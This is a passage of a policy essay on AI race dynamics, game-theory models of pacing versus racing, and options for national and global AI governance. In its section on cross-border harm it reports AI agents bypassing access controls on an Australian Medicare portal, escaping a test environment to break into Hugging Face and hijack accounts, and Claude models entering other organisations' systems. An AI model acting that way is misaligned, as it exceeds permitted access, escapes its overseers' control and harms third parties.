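- If the risk is moderate, racing and pacing are both stable. The firms would be better off pacing, but neither can get there just by slowing down if the other is set on racing. This is much like the stag hunt.
- If the risk is high, pacing is stable and unconditional racing is not, because the leader would gain by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never did.

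The moderate range runs from (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α, where g is the speed of safety research as a share of the firms' top speed, α is how fast a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β is how fast that profit shrinks with its rival's capability. With α = 2 and β = 1, the range is 0.5 to 1 if safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, and 0.1 to 0.2 if it moves at nine-tenths of it. Faster safety research therefore makes restraint possible at much lower levels of risk, though it never completely rules out a race.

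Secrecy is harmful in this model because a firm that can develop a system unnoticed can build up a lead before its rival responds. If the delay is long enough, pacing at moderate risk is no longer stable, even though both firms would prefer it, and they are back in something like a prisoner's dilemma. This is nearly the reverse of the curse of too much information. The models differ because teams in *Racing to the precipice* learn only how close the race is, whereas firms here can respond to a rival's sprint with one of their own. Real developers do watch and respond to each other, so *Cooperating against Catastrophe* seems the better guide on this point. However, it models two profit-seeking firms, and Fudenberg and Koh say only that they think it might also apply to the US and China.

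Armstrong and colleagues also cap enmity at 1, so the most hostile team considers losing the race as bad as a disaster, and no team considers it worse. The preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) lets the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence be much larger than anything a state could win. It measures this cost, C, in units where a safe victory is worth 1, and puts the chance of catastrophe in a race at 15%.

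A simplified version of their model shows how C affects the incentive to race. It assumes that two states are equally capable, that a state which races alone always wins, and that a rival's safe victory is worth nothing. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe victory later, which is worth 0.5. A lone racer gets 0.85 − 0.15C. At C = 1 this is 0.70, more than a state gets if both pause, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Above a C of about 2.3, a state prefers to pause if its rival does. At C = 4, for example, racing alone is worth only 0.25. But however large C gets, a state still does better to race if its rival races, because the rival's race exposes everyone to the catastrophe anyway. In this version, fear of catastrophe can turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt but can't end the race without some trust. At C = 4, each state would need to be about 63% sure that the other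 would pause before it paused too.

In the full model, a leader may also pause while a laggard races to overtake it, and if the cost is high enough, both states pause even without trust. Roussel and colleagues argue that states are coming to see the cost as higher. But they rely heavily on open letters and opinion polls, which are weak evidence of what leaders in Washington and Beijing believe.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a close race is not always the most dangerous kind. If the two sides are very hostile and the laggard is not far behind, the laggard may gamble on an unsafe system because it has no other way to win. In that case, the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up. They also find that making a technology safer does not always reduce the danger, because states may then deploy versions they would otherwise have held back.

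### When people know where the danger begins

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model always know how far they can safely go. In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, the economist Scott Barrett argues that such knowledge can be enough to secure cooperation. If countries know where a catastrophe begins, and avoiding it is worth far more than it costs, then, he writes, "nature herself enforces an agreement", because a country that broke it would bring the catastrophe on itself. Two experiments give some idea of whether people behave like this.

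*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) describes the first experiment. Players in groups of six started with €40 each, and in each of ten rounds they could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, or €20 a head, they kept whatever they had not paid in. If it fell short, they lost the rest of their money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the group.

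At a 90% risk, half of the groups reached the target and the others narrowly missed it. At the lower risks, the groups generally failed. Failing at 10% was quite sensible, because players in a group that paid nothing kept €36 on average, while those who paid a fair share in a successful group kept €20. At 50%, both averaged €20. At 90%, players in a group that paid nothing could expect to keep only €4, so cooperation was clearly worthwhile, yet half of the groups still failed. Those groups did worst of all, because they had paid nearly enough and then probably lost the money they had left.

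Barrett and the economist Astrid Dannenberg ran the second experiment in 2012, with students in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to 20 chips, of which ten cost €0.10 each and ten cost €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group contributed fewer chips than a threshold, each member lost €15. Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips. Others knew only that it was between 100 and 200, with every number equally likely.

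Groups that knew the threshold mostly reached it, but cooperation collapsed when they did not know it. Uncertainty about the size of the loss, which in some groups could be anything from €10 to €20, made little difference. An uncertain threshold changes each student's incentives. In a group that is just reaching a known threshold of 150, a student who holds back one expensive chip saves €1 and loses €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip in that range cuts the risk of the loss by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the student who pays for it. With the €0.05 return, the student gets €0.20 for €1 while the group as a whole gets €2, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma again.

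By the same arithmetic, an expensive chip is worth its price to the giver only if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than about 16 chips. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg tested whether such a dividing line exists and found that behaviour was highly sensitive to uncertainty around it. Students largely gave what they had pledged when they knew the threshold, but gave less when they didn't.

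The success rates in these games can't be applied directly to states. A student who loses €40 loses only an evening's pay, and no player gained from another's loss, whereas a state in a race can. The players also began with equal sums, which made a fair share easy to work out. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* repeats the first game with starting sums from €20 to €60, and, as its title indicates, the players divided the effort unfairly. Other differences make cooperation easier for states. They can negotiate for years, watch each other and punish cheats, and only two or three of them may matter.

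The effect of not knowing the threshold carries over better, because Barrett and Dannenberg had predicted it from the incentives alone. This is bad news for AI, because nobody knows at what level of capability developers would lose control, and estimates differ proportionally far more than 100 differs from 200. Governments could agree on a definite limit of their own, such as a cap on the computing power used to train a model. But a state that went slightly over it would probably not cause a catastrophe, so fear of catastrophe would not keep states within the limit, and the parties would have to enforce it themselves.

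### Does it matter who wins?

Harari's remark that it doesn't really matter who wins an AI arms race is hard to accept as it stands. If one country had a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence and its rival had a 60% chance, it would matter a great deal which of them built it, even leaving aside what each would do with a system it controlled. Harari is right only if the risk is close to 100% for both, or if people would be about equally badly off whichever country won.

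Those who want their own side to win have a serious argument. They trust their own developers to be more careful than the rival's and their own government to use its power less brutally. They also doubt that the rival would stop. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, which objected that a moratorium by one side would "hand an enormous advantage to China". A large lead might also leave time for safety. In the model in *Racing to the precipice*, a leader who is far enough ahead can take every precaution without losing the lead.

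*Against racing to AGI* (2025) replies that racing itself makes losing control of AI more likely. Researchers learn how to control AI partly by working with the systems they have, and a race gives them less time with each generation. Developers also need to be able to stop when a system is about to exceed what they can control, and competition makes stopping harder. A state deciding whether to race is therefore choosing between winning in a rush and whatever would happen without the rush.

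Some invented numbers show where the disagreement lies. Suppose a state values its own safe victory at 1, a safe victory by its rival at 0.3 and a disaster at 0. If neither side sprints, each has an even chance of winning and the risk of disaster is 10%, so the expected value is 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3), or about 0.59. If sprinting alone raises the state's chance of winning to 80%, it is worthwhile as long as the risk of disaster stays below about 32%. Someone who thinks that sprinting would raise the risk only to 20% should want to sprint. But this assumes that the rival doesn't react. If the rival sprints too, each side's chance of winning returns to 50%, and the risk of disaster is higher than if neither had sprinted.

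Much therefore depends on whether the rival would race anyway. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that so far only Washington seems to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence. It warns that by racing, the US could lose, provoke a conflict that might turn nuclear, or build an AI that itself becomes the winner. The evidence on China is mixed. Roussel and colleagues note that the head of China's Alibaba has announced a roadmap towards superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. American officials could hardly be expected to ignore these plans, even though they are a company's rather than the government's.

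The race also intensifies when each side believes its own victory would be much safer than the other's. Each then regards the other's success as little better than a disaster, which in Armstrong and colleagues' model means an enmity close to 1 on both sides. Both may be sincere, and one may even be right, but the model gives the same dangerous result.

Making second place less bad can reduce this pressure. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds profit sharing to the model, so that a developer who loses the race is less badly off. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement, because each side can withhold something if the other cheats. A promise to share the winnings of a superintelligence is harder to rely on, since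 a winner with a decisive advantage would have little to fear from breaking it.

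## Must AI rules be global, or would fewer countries do?

Most models of an AI race have only two players, and two governments would reach agreement far more easily than 193. Whether an agreement among a few countries would be enough depends on how far harm from one country's AI can spread and how many countries can build systems that could cause it.

### How harm crosses borders

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) was researching medical spending. It bypassed the access controls on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and read non-public files. This may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The damage was slight. The agent reached aggregate health statistics and internal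 file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened patient records, as Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported.

OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August but did not tell Australia until 10 September, when it emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed the email a day and a half later and took the portal offline on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about the breach on 19 September, three months after it happened. This timeline comes from government documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The government set up a taskforce and is considering a law that would make companies report such incidents. At a parliamentary inquiry, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email, according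 to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers around the world share AI models. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. Anthropic then checked more than 140,000 of its test runs and found three cases in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' systems. A researcher in Germany later found signs that OpenAI's agents had hijacked two Hugging Face accounts and probed the site as early as May, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

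None of this came close to a catastrophe, but it left the governments affected with few options. Australia could repair its portal and question Kwon, who flew in for the inquiry, but it had no power to inspect OpenAI's laboratory or stop its tests. But these cases don't prove that rules must bind every country, because both companies involved were American, and a US law requiring secure tests and prompt warnings could have covered them.

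### How many countries matter?

Very few countries can build frontier AI. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. The superpowers, the US and China, also have most of the world's top-tier computing power.

The supply of advanced chips is even more concentrated. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, set out the details in Persuasion in June 2026. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands can build. Nvidia in the US designs most of the leading chips. Large data centres are also hard to hide, because they use as much power as small cities. The Federation of American Scientists used free satellite images to follow the construction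 of one in the United Arab Emirates.

But the leaders are not far ahead. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) puts the best US models around seven months ahead of China's. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trail the frontier by about four months. Developers publish the trained parameters of open-weight models, so anyone can download, run and alter them.

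An agreement between the US and China would therefore cover nearly all frontier development today. Adding Taiwan, the Netherlands and the countries that host the largest data centres would bring the total to perhaps a dozen governments and cover most of the equipment too.

A group this small would be enough only while dangerous systems need rare and conspicuous equipment. Suppose that training such a system today takes a data centre drawing 1,000 megawatts, and that better chips and algorithms halve the power needed every year. The requirement would fall to about 31 megawatts after five years and about 1 megawatt after ten, which many companies and universities could supply. If it halved every six months, it would reach 1 megawatt in five years. These rates are hypothetical, but Miotti thinks that within a few years the resources needed to build superintelligence could become too small to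 monitor.

An outsider that could buy enough chips would not have to wait for costs to fall. Finke notes that the fastest frontier data centre so far was built in about four months, and that the fastest planned gigawatt-scale (1,000-megawatt) one would take twelve. The group might have less than a year to persuade or stop a newcomer. If its members were holding back, they would also give the newcomer time to catch up, though it might progress more slowly without newer models to copy.

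Open-weight models are another reason a small group of countries would not be enough. Even if one developer keeps a dangerous model private, another company may publish an equally capable one a few months later, and no government can recall the copies. So the group would have to include every country whose developers publish models close to the frontier.

### One country's lead, or the threat of sabotage

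Some people would rather rely on American power than on an agreement. Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues that this power has done far more than the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, because most American allies went without the bomb when they believed the US would defend them. But a promise of protection works on allies, and the main rival in AI is China. Such a promise can also take the place of a weapon, but governments want AI for their economies as well as their armies.

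A lead could still give the US time for safety, but a seven-month lead would allow only about seven months of extra precautions before China caught up. The US would also have to choose to use the time that way. The agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal belonged to a company in the leading country, so being ahead evidently does not make a developer careful.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes deterrence instead. A state close to building superintelligence threatens its rivals because it could dominate them if it keeps control of the system, and endanger everyone if it doesn't. The rivals therefore have a reason to sabotage the project, at first covertly and, as a last resort, by attacking its data centres. If every state expects this, none should try to build superintelligence. The paper calls this Mutual Assured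 AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. It needs no treaty, and only a few states need to be able to carry out the sabotage.

The threat of sabotage can deter a country even if the sabotage might fail. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a country gets 4 for racing alone and 3 if both sides hold back. If sabotage would cut the lone racer's payoff to 1, holding back is the better choice when sabotage has more than a one-in-three chance of success.

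Sabotage has a more mixed record. Stuxnet, a computer virus probably built by the US and Israel together, disabled equipment in Iran's uranium enrichment plants. Thierer (2023), in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, says it seems to have delayed the Iranian programme for a time. But the virus spread to computers outside Iran, and in early 2023 inspectors reportedly found traces of nearly weapons-grade material at an Iranian site. Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a US think tank, expects states to consider sabotaging AI projects in similar ways and warns that such attacks could escalate into wider conflict. The danger would be much greater if the target, unlike Iran, had nuclear weapons.

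Deterrence also depends on rivals agreeing, at least tacitly, on what would provoke an attack. A government that misjudges the limit may be bombed for a project it considered routine. If training comes to need few enough resources that developers can hide it or spread it over many small sites, saboteurs will have trouble finding their targets.

### Agreements among a few

A treaty between the US and China would avoid the delays of a worldwide negotiation. Even the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a worldwide halt to work on superintelligence, would begin with a council of only those two countries, according to MIRI's *Summary* of its draft agreement. But both countries would have to want a treaty. Chatham House, a British think tank, says the US has no incentive to restrain its industry by treaty when it could regulate at home. China cannot accept checks that give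 outsiders access to the weights (trained parameters) of its models.

So far the United States and China have agreed only to talk and to set up a channel for AI incidents. *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), published in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, compares the channel with the hotline that Washington and Moscow installed in 1963. Both sides then knew what a nuclear incident looked like, whereas nobody has defined an AI incident. The article also warns that the two powers could end up writing the rules for everyone else. That would be unfair, but it could still prevent a catastrophe. The practical problem is that countries with no say in the rules would have less reason to turn away developers who wanted to escape them.

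A larger club could give countries a reason to join. Its members would agree on safety rules and sell advanced chips, or open their markets, only to countries that followed them. If losing the chips lowered a country's payoff in the prisoner's dilemma by more than 1, it would do better to join and hold back than to race alone. Since a few members control the chip supply, the club would not need the consent of the countries it wanted to influence.

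This would probably work well on countries that must import their chips, but those countries are not leading in AI. It would work less well on China, which is spending heavily to develop its own chips, and hardly at all on the US, whose companies design most of the best ones. Carrying out the threat also weakens it, because a country that loses its supply has a strong reason to develop a replacement. Thierer adds that strict export controls can drive researchers and companies abroad and that new sellers may take over the trade, so controls need the support of many countries. Rival clubs could also undo each other's work. The Tribune notes that India has joined Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on technology and supply chains, but has stayed out of WAICO, the AI organisation that China promotes. A country that disliked one club's safety rules might buy from the other.

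### National laws and company promises

One country's law can have worldwide effects without any international agreement. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's most capable models. The company could comply only by disabling the models for everyone, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*. The order affected users worldwide but covered only one company's products, and Anthropic said that rival systems could reproduce the weakness that prompted it.

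The European Union has few frontier developers but a large market, so its AI Act regulates foreign companies that sell there. In October, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the EU's AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins, and that lawyers disputed whether the Act applied. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale, according to Hardwareluxx, but a European Commission official argued that it could apply if a model escaped from a test and affected the EU market. By then the Commission had asked for information but had not found a violation.

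This dispute shows a limit of any law that spreads through trade. A developer might lose control of a system long before trying to sell it, and a company that plans to keep its best system for its own use doesn't need European customers. The government of the country where a laboratory operates is best placed to make it safe.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay that calls for slowing frontier development until developers can credibly control their models. He wants independent evaluators inside AI companies, common standards agreed across the industry, and cooperation among democracies and with China. OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the call. In a related letter, "Pacing the Frontier", employees of AI companies asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI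 development.

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six American technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* questions who would choose the evaluators and suggests that the companies hope to head off regulation. It also notes that US antitrust law may forbid competitors from agreeing to limit output. A government could grant an exemption, but then the scheme would no longer depend on the companies alone. Self-interest is a weaker objection than it sounds, because a company that fears being overtaken has a selfish reason to want its rivals to slow down too. It matters more whether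 anyone can hold the company to its promise when slowing down becomes expensive.

A company could instead pause by itself. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, suggests that it should move its researchers to safety and product work and resume training if its rivals do not follow. It could define the pause to suit its own organisation, and the antitrust problem should be smaller because competitors would not be making an agreement. Irving doubts that it would be any easier to persuade companies to promise to pause if others do, because they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals. The pausing company would face the same difficulty in judging whether anyone had followed it. Still, a short pause carries only modest risk, and it could show whether other companies are racing only from fear. It would do less to slow Chinese developers, who are also outside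 the White House accord.

### Thierer's case against global control

Thierer thinks a worldwide regulator for AI would be unworkable and unwise. He doesn't expect any great power to give up a capability that its adversaries may be developing in secret. When an open letter called for a six-month pause on the largest models in March 2023, the British government published a plan to speed up AI growth on the same day. Violations are also harder to spot with AI than with nuclear weapons, because computing power and data are everywhere and have many harmless uses, while uranium and centrifuges are scarce and have few. States also cheat, as the Soviet Union did when it signed the treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly developed them on a massive scale.

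He also thinks successful regulation would be dangerous. The same research can lead to a killer robot or to a machine that helps a paralysed person walk, so a regulator trying to prevent every misuse would have to watch scientists everywhere, all the time. Researchers might avoid useful work for fear of losing their secrets, and governments could use the surveillance to repress people. A country that held back could also be vulnerable to one that had not.

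Thierer would rely mainly on constant communication between governments, professional standards and narrowly targeted export controls. His model is the internet, whose engineers developed common standards without a world regulator by seeking what they called "rough consensus". Everyone gains by following the internet's standards, because a computer that ignores them can't connect, but a developer that ignores a limit on AI training may get ahead of those who respect it. Voluntary standards can spread good testing methods among developers who want to use them, but they give little protection against a developer who doesn't.

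His worry about surveillance applies more to rules for individual researchers than to rules for frontier training. He wrote in 2023 that people could do AI research at home on ordinary consumer hardware. That is true of some research, but inspectors looking for frontier training today would need to watch only a limited number of very large buildings. His argument about whether great powers would join is stronger.

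### The case for a worldwide ban

Miotti thinks governments should prohibit superintelligence everywhere. He argues that it would be an agent with its own aims, not a weapon that people could direct, and that no known method would keep it under control. Even if someone found such a method, a rival could ignore it. The narrow supply of chips and the size of the data centres make a ban enforceable for now, so governments should act before training becomes cheap.

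He says that no country has an interest in anyone developing a technology that could overpower every government. Like Harari's claim that everyone loses an AI race, this depends on loss of control being likely, so advocates of a ban have to convince leaders that it is. In 2025 Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, who agree on very little else, both called for a ban.

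Miotti's ban would apply worldwide, but not every state would need to sign it. Members would use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence to enforce it on anyone outside the group. Outsiders would be coerced to follow a rule they had not accepted.

Miotti and Thierer disagree less about technology than their conclusions suggest. Thierer thinks software and cheap hardware are already very hard to police, and Miotti expects them to become so. Miotti concludes that governments must act while they still can, whereas Thierer concludes that control will either fail or become oppressive. If training gets much cheaper, a ban that begins with a few data centres will eventually have to cover many smaller ones, and Thierer's objections will grow stronger each year. MIRI's draft already covers clusters of as few as 16 advanced chips. Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) believe their proposal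 in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would be technically sufficient if states adopted it today, but they accept that progress in AI could weaken it and that the political will does not yet exist.

A ban would then give researchers time to learn how to control AI, and its value would depend on how much they learned before the ban stopped working. It could also come too late. Leicht recalls in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that the naval arms race continued for four years after the First World War despite its cost. The leading powers agreed to limit their fleets in 1922, once Britain could no longer afford the race and the US had little need of more ships. AI companies and their governments can still afford to race and still have reason to do so.

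### Which risks need every state?

The number of governments that must take part depends on who can cause the harm.

| Danger | Who must take part today | What could enlarge the group |
|---|---|---|
| Losing control of a frontier AI system | The US and China, plus suppliers of advanced chips and hosts of the largest data centres | Cheaper training, or chips from new suppliers |
| AI agents that hack organisations abroad | The developer's home country | More countries with capable developers |
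| Use of a published AI model to make a pandemic virus | Every country where someone could publish such a model or make the virus | Very little, as the group is already close to worldwide |
| Nuclear war | The nuclear powers for restraint, and every other state for not building the bomb | New nuclear powers |

For frontier AI, a small agreement now would be better than a worldwide one in ten years. But it would have to admit new members as more countries became able to build dangerous systems, which could happen quickly if developers release their models' weights. One badly supervised laboratory anywhere could be enough to start an engineered pandemic, so the case for binding every state is much stronger for engineered pandemics than for frontier AI, at least while building frontier AI takes a data centre that uses as much power as a small town.

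## What would globalism ask of nations, and could it go too far?

An agreement to prevent engineered pandemics would have to bind nearly every state, including many whose voters dislike taking orders from abroad. In his 2020 speech, Harari tried to reassure such people that the globalism he defended, "a commitment to some global rules", wouldn't require nations to set up a global government, abandon their traditions or let in unlimited numbers of immigrants. He said the rules would respect each nation's uniqueness and "only regulate the relations between nations".

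AI rules could hardly stay within that last limit. A ban on invading a neighbour regulates relations between nations, but a limit on training AI models regulates what a company does in a data centre in Texas. A rule on DNA synthesis would likewise regulate what a biologist in Lagos may order. To keep such rules, a state has to pass laws that restrict its own citizens, and it may have to let foreigners check that those citizens comply. None of this requires a world government or immigration, so Harari's exclusions still hold. But states would give up some control over their internal affairs, which is a large part of what people mean by sovereignty.

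Harari also claimed that "good nationalists must be also globalists", since protecting one's compatriots now requires working with foreigners. This is persuasive when an agreement would make a country safer. But in a prisoner's dilemma, a country does even better if its rivals hold back and it doesn't. One World Trust's *Is Yuval Harari Really Against Global Democracy and Global Government?* makes this objection to his claim that national interests and cooperation don't conflict. Whether they conflict depends on the payoffs. A good nationalist may accept rules for their own country only in exchange for binding the others.

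Two years before the speech, Harari had asked for more in his essay *We need a post-liberal order now*. He wrote that people should give some of their loyalty to humankind and must sometimes put its interests ahead of their nation's, which could mean real sacrifice. A nationalist could accept everything in the speech and still reject the essay. The difference matters most for a country that expects to win an AI race safely, because self-interest gives it little reason to accept limits.

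### Is the World Cup a good model?

Harari's model for globalism is the football World Cup, where people cheer for their own nation under rules that all the nations share. France and Croatia can't play each other until they agree on what counts as a goal. Harari told the journalist Ben Spencer in a 2022 interview in Air Mail that there would be no World Cup "if every nation invents its own set of rules".

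He is right, and this is why football's basic rules are so easy to keep. Suppose a match is worth 1 to each team and playing no match is worth 0. A team that insists on its own rules gets no match, so it gains nothing, even if nobody punishes it. Game theorists call this a coordination problem. Countries solve many such problems with little enforcement, such as agreeing on telephone codes.

Limits on AI have more in common with football's ban on doping. Suppose that winning is worth 10 and that two clean teams each have a 50% chance of it, so each can expect 5. A drug raises a team's chance to 70% against a clean opponent but does 1 unit of damage to its players' health. A team that dopes alone can expect 7 − 1 = 6, and its clean opponent 3. If both dope, their chances are equal again and each can expect 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so agreeing on the rule is not enough. Football also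 needs officials who test players, sometimes between matches, and suspend those who fail. If the testers caught only one cheat in ten, the punishment would have to exceed 10, the value of a victory, to outweigh the gain of 1.

Football can also easily go on without countries that stay out, because a team that rejects the rules doesn't play and the others lose nothing. But if a state rejects limits on AI, it can keep developing the technology, and everyone else shares the risk.

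The World Cup also depends on much more than "some global rules". Schneider (2018) points out in *When Globalism Outscores Nationalism* that FIFA, which governs world football, has more member countries than the UN. Referees give rulings on the spot, and a player's national parliament can't overturn a red card. FIFA can exclude countries, and it suspended Russia in 2022 after the invasion of Ukraine. Anyone who took the comparison seriously would want an AI agency with inspectors, quick rulings and the power to exclude members.

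Such an agency could go wrong as FIFA did. Schneider writes that its former head, Sepp Blatter, "stopped at nothing to cling to his position". Countries that disliked how he ran football had no rival World Cup to join. In 2015 he announced he would step down, days after American prosecutors charged a group of football officials with corruption. The pressure on him came from a national government that FIFA did not control.

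Harari conceded that agreeing on dangerous technologies would be "much more difficult than football". He thought it possible because countries had already done something that once seemed impossible. For thousands of years any two neighbouring countries might go to war within a year, but nobody now expects France and Germany to fight. France and Germany did more than agree on rules, though, because in the early 1950s they and four other countries put their coal and steel industries under a common authority whose decisions bound them all. By 2022 Harari was less hopeful, and told Spencer that the world's failure to cooperate over Covid made him pessimistic about AI.

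### Other meanings of globalism

People who argue about globalism often mean different things by it. The historian Or Rosenboim, in *The Emergence of Globalism* (2017), uses the word for a debate in Britain and the US in the 1940s, when writers tried to design a political order for a world that war had connected. Some wanted a federation of democracies. The political theorist David Mitrany preferred separate international agencies, each with one practical job, and a committee in Chicago drafted a world constitution.

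Another historian, Quinn Slobodian, describes a globalism of markets in *Globalists* (2018). Economists such as Friedrich Hayek and Wilhelm Röpke wanted international rules that would protect trade and property from national governments, including elected ones. Many people who lost factory jobs mean something like this when they complain about globalism. In a public conversation, Anderson and Harari (2017) discussed the complaint that global elites had changed these workers' lives without asking permission. Someone can share that complaint and still want a treaty on AI, since limiting a dangerous technology differs from opening markets.

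"Globalist" is also a term of abuse for someone who supposedly puts foreigners or an international elite before their own country. Antisemites use it as a code word for Jews, drawing on the old conspiracy theory that Jews secretly control banks and governments. The American Jewish Committee lists it in its glossary of antisemitic terms. Many people who use the word don't mean it as a reference to Jews, but listeners can't always tell.

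President Trump told the UN on 25 September 2018, "We reject the ideology of globalism, and we embrace the doctrine of patriotism," according to UN News' *US President Trump rejects globalism in speech*. He called the International Criminal Court an "unelected, unaccountable, global bureaucracy" and objected to any international body governing migration. But he did not reject working with other countries. He said the US would always choose "independence and cooperation" over "global governance, control and domination", according to Oman Observer's *Trump denounces globalism at UN*.

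Harari's speech at Davos sixteen months later was partly a reply to Trump's UN speech, though to some extent they were talking about different things. Harari was defending rules that states agree to, while Trump was attacking institutions that claim power over people who never accepted it. Trump also insisted in his speech that Iran must not get nuclear weapons. Iran had already promised not to build them when it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so he was in effect asking another country to keep a global rule.

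They also disagree about substance, at least on AI. In September 2026 Trump told the UN General Assembly that proposals for international regulation of AI were a "globalist scheme" (The Standard, *Trump beats 'America first' drum at UN as allies tread carefully*). His technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, had said at a summit that February that the US "totally" rejected global governance of AI because it would mean bureaucracy and "centralised control" (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). Yet the US signed a joint declaration on AI at the same summit (Brookings, *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*), so it evidently accepts some kinds of common commitment.

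### How much authority?

Global arrangements differ in how much a state gives up when it joins.

| Arrangement | What a state gives up | What it could mean for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Shared standards | Nothing it can't take back at once | Countries test models for dangerous abilities in the same way |
| Binding minimum rules | The right to do certain things it has agreed not to do | A treaty caps the computing power that anyone may use to train a model |
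| Pooled authority | The final say in one field, where others can outvote it | An international agency decides who may train frontier models |
| World federation | Control of military force and of all global matters | A world parliament passes AI laws and a world police force enforces them |

The philosopher Immanuel Kant belongs near the second row. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) he proposed a league of free states that would promise to keep the peace but have no power to coerce one another. He thought that reason called for a world republic, but that states would not accept one, so the league was the best available substitute.

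Harari's definition belongs in the same row, but he has sometimes gone further. In 2017 the psychologist Jonathan Haidt asked him why a global government would turn out more like Denmark than like Russia or Honduras. Haidt pointed out that national governments had dealt with CFCs, the gases that damaged the ozone layer, without a world government. According to Anderson and Harari, Harari replied that countries can agree on trade because both sides gain, but when everyone must accept losses, as with climate change, they need "some overarching authority, real authority". He admitted that it most likely wouldn't be a democracy.

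One World Trust reports that Harari has since called a single global government "a bad idea". Its article also quotes a 2012 version of his book *Sapiens*, in which he asked whether one would be simpler. In 2017 he wanted real authority because agreements are hardest to reach when each country must bear a loss, and he doesn't explain in his 2020 speech how milder rules would overcome this problem.

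In 1945, soon after Hiroshima, Albert Einstein proposed that the US, the Soviet Union and Britain set up a world government with power over military matters. Bess wants a broader federation and expects it to take until about 2150. A reformed UN would handle military security, climate change and dangerous technologies, while national governments would keep doing most of the everyday work.

The One World Trust article defends much the same idea and argues that Harari has overlooked it. It says he rejects a government that would replace nations, whereas a federation would only add a layer above them. It points out that the United States did better under a federal government than as a loose confederation before 1789. However, the thirteen states had just fought a war on the same side and mostly shared a language. Their federation also fell into civil war 72 years later, when eleven states tried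 to leave. A world federation might likewise turn wars between countries into civil wars.

The political scientist Alexander Wendt goes further than any of them in *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003), though he predicts a world state rather than proposing one. He argues that states and peoples fight to be recognised as equals, and that these struggles become intolerably destructive as weapons improve. He concludes that the only stable outcome is for all of them to recognise one another and for a common authority to control organised force. Even if he is right about the direction, a catastrophe could interrupt the process.

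A narrow rule can also be intrusive. A treaty that only capped the computing power used for training would belong in the second row of the table, but as training got cheaper, the parties might need to inspect thousands of buildings to enforce it.

### Could it lead to a lasting tyranny?

Kant thought that one monarchy ruling the whole world would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy. The economist Bryan Caplan worries more that a despotism like this would last. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), he argues that totalitarian governments have usually weakened because new leaders didn't share the old ones' convictions, as happened after Stalin and Mao, and because people could see that life was better in freer countries. A government that ruled everyone would face no such comparison and no foreign enemy. Better surveillance could help it stop dissent early, and longer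 lifespans could postpone succession.

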